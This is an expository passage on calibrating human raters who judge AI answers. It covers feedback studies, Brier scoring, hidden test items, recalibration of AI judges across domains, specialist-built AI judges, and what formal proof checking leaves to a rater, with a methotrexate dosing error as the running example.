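Forecasters may judge their own ability better than chess players do because they state a probability and then see what happened, thousands of times. Chess players get a rating for how well they play, but nobody scores their estimates of their own skill.

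In controlled experiments, feedback mostly affects bias. For *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) gave about half of 518 adults feedback after every judgment on a perceptual task. The feedback brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, but it did not improve their metacognitive sensitivity (how well their confidence distinguished correct judgments from incorrect ones), even after seven days of training.

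Feedback on harder professional work can fail even to reduce overconfidence. In *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 69 residents diagnosed 12 cases and got fewer than half right. Those who received feedback were just as overconfident about their wrong diagnoses as those who didn't, and more underconfident about their right ones. Their average confidence was 0.8 points higher for right diagnoses than for wrong ones, compared with 1.2 points in the group without feedback. This exploratory comparison suggests that feedback may have made their confidence less informative about whether they were right.

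People can also become better calibrated without feedback. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, participants' underconfidence fell from 14.5 to 6.3 points during the experiment, and fell reliably even in the group that got no feedback. A company that only compared its raters before and after training could mistake the effect of practice for the effect of the training.

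### Calibration training

Trainers can also show people how their confidence compares with their accuracy overall. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, call this performance feedback. For example, a trainer might tell a rater, "When you said 90%, you were right 70% of the time." They contrast it with environmental feedback, which teaches the subject itself, such as telling a doctor that a high fever is associated with pneumonia.

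Stone and Opel tested performance feedback and subject teaching on judgments about art history. Feedback reduced overconfidence but didn't help people tell when they were likely to be right. Teaching did help with that, but it made people more overconfident. Atir and Dunning found that lessons on finance and GPS had a similar side effect. A company that gives its molecular biologists a short course in pharmacology should therefore expect them to need calibration training as well.

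Calibration training can be quick. Stone and Opel describe a 1980 study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After each session, a researcher spent five to ten minutes going over the person's calibration curve with them. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the first session. When people predicted football results in a study by Benson and Önkal, feedback on calibration reduced their overconfidence, but feedback on how well their confidence separated right from wrong predictions didn't improve anything.

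*Stay calibrated* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team's guide for practitioners, compares calibration to physical fitness, which people build through habit, feedback and repetition. The comparison is fair with respect to bias. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues followed thousands of forecasters for three years and found overconfidence of only 3%, which training and teamwork together reduced to 1%.

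Better calibration in one field may not carry over to another. Suppose a biologist learns to report 90% confidence in their judgments of biochemistry answers and is right 90% of the time. If they also report 90% confidence on dosing answers but are right only 60% of the time, they are overconfident by 30 points. To avoid this, they would have to notice that dosing is harder for them, which takes more than a habit of raising or lowering their confidence across the board.

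### Paying for honest confidence

A company can pay raters according to their Brier scores. This is a "proper scoring rule", meaning that raters expect to do best by reporting what they actually believe. Suppose a rater believes a verdict has a probability p of being right and reports r. The penalty is (1 − r)² if the verdict is right and r² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$$

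The rater's expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², where p is how confident the rater is and r is the confidence they report. Only the second term depends on r, and it is zero only when r equals p. A rater who is 80% sure expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 80% and 0.20 for reporting 100%.

Many rules that look just as fair reward exaggeration. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the reported confidence r and the outcome, which is 1 − r for a right verdict and r for a wrong one. A rater who is 80% sure would expect to lose 0.32 by reporting 80% but only 0.20 by reporting 100%. A prize for the rater with the best Brier score can have the same effect, because someone who only cares about coming first may gain by gambling on extreme reports.

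Even a proper scoring rule penalizes small exaggerations only lightly. A rater who is 80% confident but reports 90% adds only 0.01 to their expected penalty, so if a full point is worth a dollar, honest reporting earns them one cent more per verdict.

Proper scoring also doesn't give raters accurate beliefs. Decker, of Rutgers University, describes a squared-error rule for students' rain forecasts. A forecast of 50% always loses 2.5 points, while a forecast of 0% loses 10 if it rains. Students regularly made 10-point mistakes, even though their instructor had warned them about overconfidence. The debate judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues also had a proper scoring rule but were still overconfident when they felt nearly certain.

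Rater B has a better Brier score than rater A because B is more confident in right verdicts than in wrong ones, so payment might encourage people to get better at this. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues tested the idea over eight training sessions in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (2019). People judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4, while the computer adjusted the difficulty to keep accuracy at about 75%. One group of 29 earned points based on one minus the Brier score, and another 32 people earned points for how well they judged the images.

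The first group's calibration scores improved, and the gain carried over to a memory task they had not trained on. Their metacognitive efficiency also rose on the images. But when the researchers analyzed bias and efficiency separately, they couldn't tell whether the improvement in either had carried over to the memory task.

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, showed that the rise in efficiency may not have come from training. In the first session, nobody earned points and a rating of 1 meant "very low confidence". From the second session, a 1 was scored as a 0% chance of being right. Guessing between two images gives a 50% chance, so people had good reason to give higher ratings. Efficiency rose abruptly between these two sessions, and the reanalysis found no reliable improvement after that. Rouy and colleagues then trained 18 new people with the same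 scale and payment throughout, and found moderate evidence that efficiency did not improve.

Eighteen is a small number, and a review of 46 articles found more encouraging results. *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, by Zhai, Yang and colleagues, reports average improvements of about 0.5 standard deviations in bias, 0.3 in sensitivity and 0.6 in efficiency. But the review covers very different kinds of training and includes studies that didn't assign people at random. For now, a company should expect payment and practice to improve bias, but it shouldn't count on a gain in sensitivity without measuring it.

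### Answering first and explaining back

Raters can give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In both experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people did this and still moved towards wrong AI answers, so answering first is not much protection by itself. Since everyone answered first, we can't tell whether they would have done worse without this step.

The rater's first answer can still be useful, because a company can check whether it differs from the AI's answer without asking how sure the rater is. Suppose an AI system answers 75 of 100 two-option questions correctly, a rater answers 60 correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 45 questions, including 15 of the AI's 25 errors. Sending those 45 questions to a specialist would catch up to 15 errors, compared with about 11 for 45 random questions. If the rater answered 80 correctly, they would disagree on only 35 questions,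 including 20 of the AI's errors. The method therefore works best with raters who already know a good deal, and it misses every error the rater shares with the AI.

Asking raters an open-ended question before they see the AI's answer could also change how they judge their own knowledge. Recalling an answer is harder than finding one plausible, so a biologist who would wrongly accept a daily methotrexate tablet might realise they don't know the schedule if first asked, "How often should a patient with arthritis take this drug?" This could improve sensitivity, but only on the points the question covers, and the experiments above didn't test it.

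Explaining an answer back works in a similar way. A biologist judging an answer about a drug would have to explain the dose as well as the enzyme. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, people rated their own understanding of everyday objects lower after trying to explain how they work. This is a change in bias, and it would improve sensitivity only if raters lost more confidence in their wrong verdicts than in their right ones. The fall in average ratings doesn't show that this would happen, or that failing to explain an everyday object such as a zip makes people more careful when they judge answers about drugs.

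### Hidden test items

A company can find out how often raters are right without relying on their confidence. It can mix answers that specialists have already checked into the ordinary work, without telling raters which ones they are, and compare the raters' verdicts with the specialists'. It can also use these answers to test whether a rater's confidence is too high and whether it is higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones.

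A useful test needs more items than one might expect. If a rater is right on a share p of n items, the 95% interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a rater judges 100 specialist-checked items and gets 70% right, the margin of error is 9 points, so the rater's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. Halving the margin takes 400 items. Specialists need to check each item only once, however many raters judge it.

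A random sample of answers is a poor test of whether a rater catches rare errors. If an AI system is right 98% of the time, 100 random answers will include only about two wrong ones. The company can add more wrong answers, but then a larger share of the rater's rejections will be justified in the test than in ordinary work. Suppose a rater judges 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and rejects 5 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. Of those 35 rejections, 30, or 86%, are justified. Among 1,000 ordinary answers, of which 20 are wrong, the same rater would reject 12 wrong answers and 98 right ones, so only 11% of the rejections would be justified. The rater would still catch 60% of the wrong answers in ordinary work, provided the planted errors resemble the real ones. Because the test included only 50 wrong answers, that estimate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

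The items have to come from the field the rater is judging. A biologist who gets 90% on biochemistry items may get 60% on dosing items, and the biochemistry results would not reveal this. Self-assessment can also vary between tasks within one case. In *First-year medical students' calibration bias and accuracy across clinical reasoning activities* (Cleary, Konopasky and colleagues, 2019), 157 students questioned and examined a virtual patient with anaemia. They thought experts would call 63% of their questions essential, but the true figure was 17%, an overestimate of 46 points. For the physical examination, they guessed 70% and the true figure was 34%, an overestimate of 36 points. Kahneman and Klein also observed that professionals' skill is uneven. A test for dosing raters should therefore include dosing schedules as well as dose calculations.

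Test items also go out of date, because raters may come to recognise them and a newly trained model may make different mistakes. Goldfarb and colleagues face a related problem in testing AI systems rather than raters. They aim to keep about 65% of their questions fixed to compare results over time, replace the others as the subject changes, and keep every question secret from AI developers.

### Correcting confidence in a new field

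A company with an answer key can correct a rater's confidence statistically, as in the example of rater C. It would be convenient if a correction calculated from biochemistry items also worked for dosing. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, September 2026) tested this kind of transfer on AI judges, which gave the probability that an answer was correct. The tasks came from eight areas, including mathematics, summarising and writing code.

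One correction, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the judge's odds by a number T. If T is 2, a report of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). Another, Platt scaling, does the same and also moves all the reports up or down. The table shows results for eight small AI judges.

| Correction | Answers used to fit it | Mean change in Brier score | Cases in which it made the score worse |
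|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 24 from another area | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | 16 from the same area | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | 24 from another area | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt | 16 from the same area | −0.136 | 12% |

The simpler correction transferred fairly well to a new area, but the more flexible one didn't, probably because it moves all the reports up or down to match how often answers were right in the old area. With either method, 16 answers from the new area were more useful than 24 from another.

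The averages make all four corrections look more effective than they are, because the judges' original Brier score of 0.414 was far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always reporting 50%. Corrections are more likely to hurt better judges. For four stronger models, Platt scaling fitted on another area made the score worse in 55% of cases. These models were also small by current standards, and with only 40 questions per area, the individual results are noisy.

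Afrin and Shihab prove with an example that knowing a judge's accuracy in a new field isn't enough to show whether a correction will work there. A judge gives half the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the rest a 75% chance, and those figures are exactly right in the old field. In one new field they are still exactly right. In another they are off by 50 points, because the answers given 25% are correct 75% of the time and those given 75% are correct 25% of the time. The judge's reports are the same in both new fields, and half the answers are correct in both, so without further assumptions, only checked answers from the new field can show which case applies. A biologist whose most confident verdicts on dosing are the least accurate would be in the second case.

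Neither correction can improve sensitivity if it keeps the reports in the same order. Correction can also make decisions worse. When the researchers accepted only answers with a corrected probability of at least 50% and counted a refusal to decide as half an error, Platt scaling raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728 because it pushed too many reports below the cut-off.

### AI judges built from specialists' reasoning

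Instead of asking biologists to judge dosing, a company could ask pharmacists to explain how they do it and build an AI judge from their explanations. Goldfarb and colleagues describe such a method in their paper of October 2026:

1. Senior specialists assess real AI answers and explain what they looked for.
2. Researchers turn the explanations into written standards and revise them until other specialists can apply them consistently.
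3. A largely separate group of specialists uses the standards to label a set of answers, and a senior specialist settles disagreements.
4. Engineers adjust an AI judge until it reproduces those labels, then test it on answers they held back.

This could work well for the methotrexate answer. If a pharmacist says to check the schedule first, the judge will check it every time, and a biologist could use the same written standard.

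The tests so far concern news rather than medicine. One judge sorted the sources cited in AI answers into six types, such as scholarly or commercial. Its labels had an F1 score of 0.81 when compared with specialists' labels. F1 penalises both false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1. Another judge, which assessed political neutrality, scored 0.86. Checking whether factual claims are true needed a more complex system, which the researchers had not yet validated.

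They also compared their guided source judge with two that AI coding agents built without specialist guidance. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the guided judge scored 0.79 at spotting bad sources, and the others scored 0.30 and 0.03. The gap probably overstates what specialists' reasoning adds, because the agents had seen no specialist labels and had invented their own scales, while the guided judge had learned the categories that defined a bad source. Even the guided judge's scores for whole answers correlated with the specialists' scores at only 0.37.

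Such a judge inherits the specialists' limits as well as their knowledge, because anything they all overlook will be missing from both the written standards and the answer key. These tests also did not check whether the judge can identify its own errors, so a company would still need specialist-checked items to decide which of the judge's verdicts to trust.

### What a computer-checked proof leaves to the rater

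For some work, a computer can check the reasoning completely. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes a statement in a formal language and supplies a proof, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. If the check succeeds, nobody has to judge whether the argument is sound, so a rater's confidence in the proof no longer matters. A faulty proof fails the check however fluent or long it is.

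The rater still has to decide whether the formal statement matches what was intended. Suppose an AI system writes a program that recommends doses, with a proof that no patient will ever get more than 15 mg of methotrexate a day. Even if the proof is flawless, the program could recommend 15 mg every day to a patient who should take that much once a week. The statement should have set a weekly limit, but a biologist rating the program might not notice.

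A statement about a program can also be true without showing that the program works. A sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in order", unless the statement also requires the output to contain the original items. A theorem about all patients who weigh both less than 40 kg and more than 50 kg is true of any program, because there are no such patients.

A formal statement is often much shorter than its proof, so a specialist may have time to read it carefully. Raters can also test the statement on cases where they know the right outcome. If a statement about safe dosing allows a schedule that a pharmacist knows to be fatal, the statement is wrong even if its proof is valid. But a biologist rating the work would need the pharmacist to supply that case. A proof also can't establish how much methotrexate a human body tolerates. The proof has to assume a limit,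 and someone with the right knowledge must check it.
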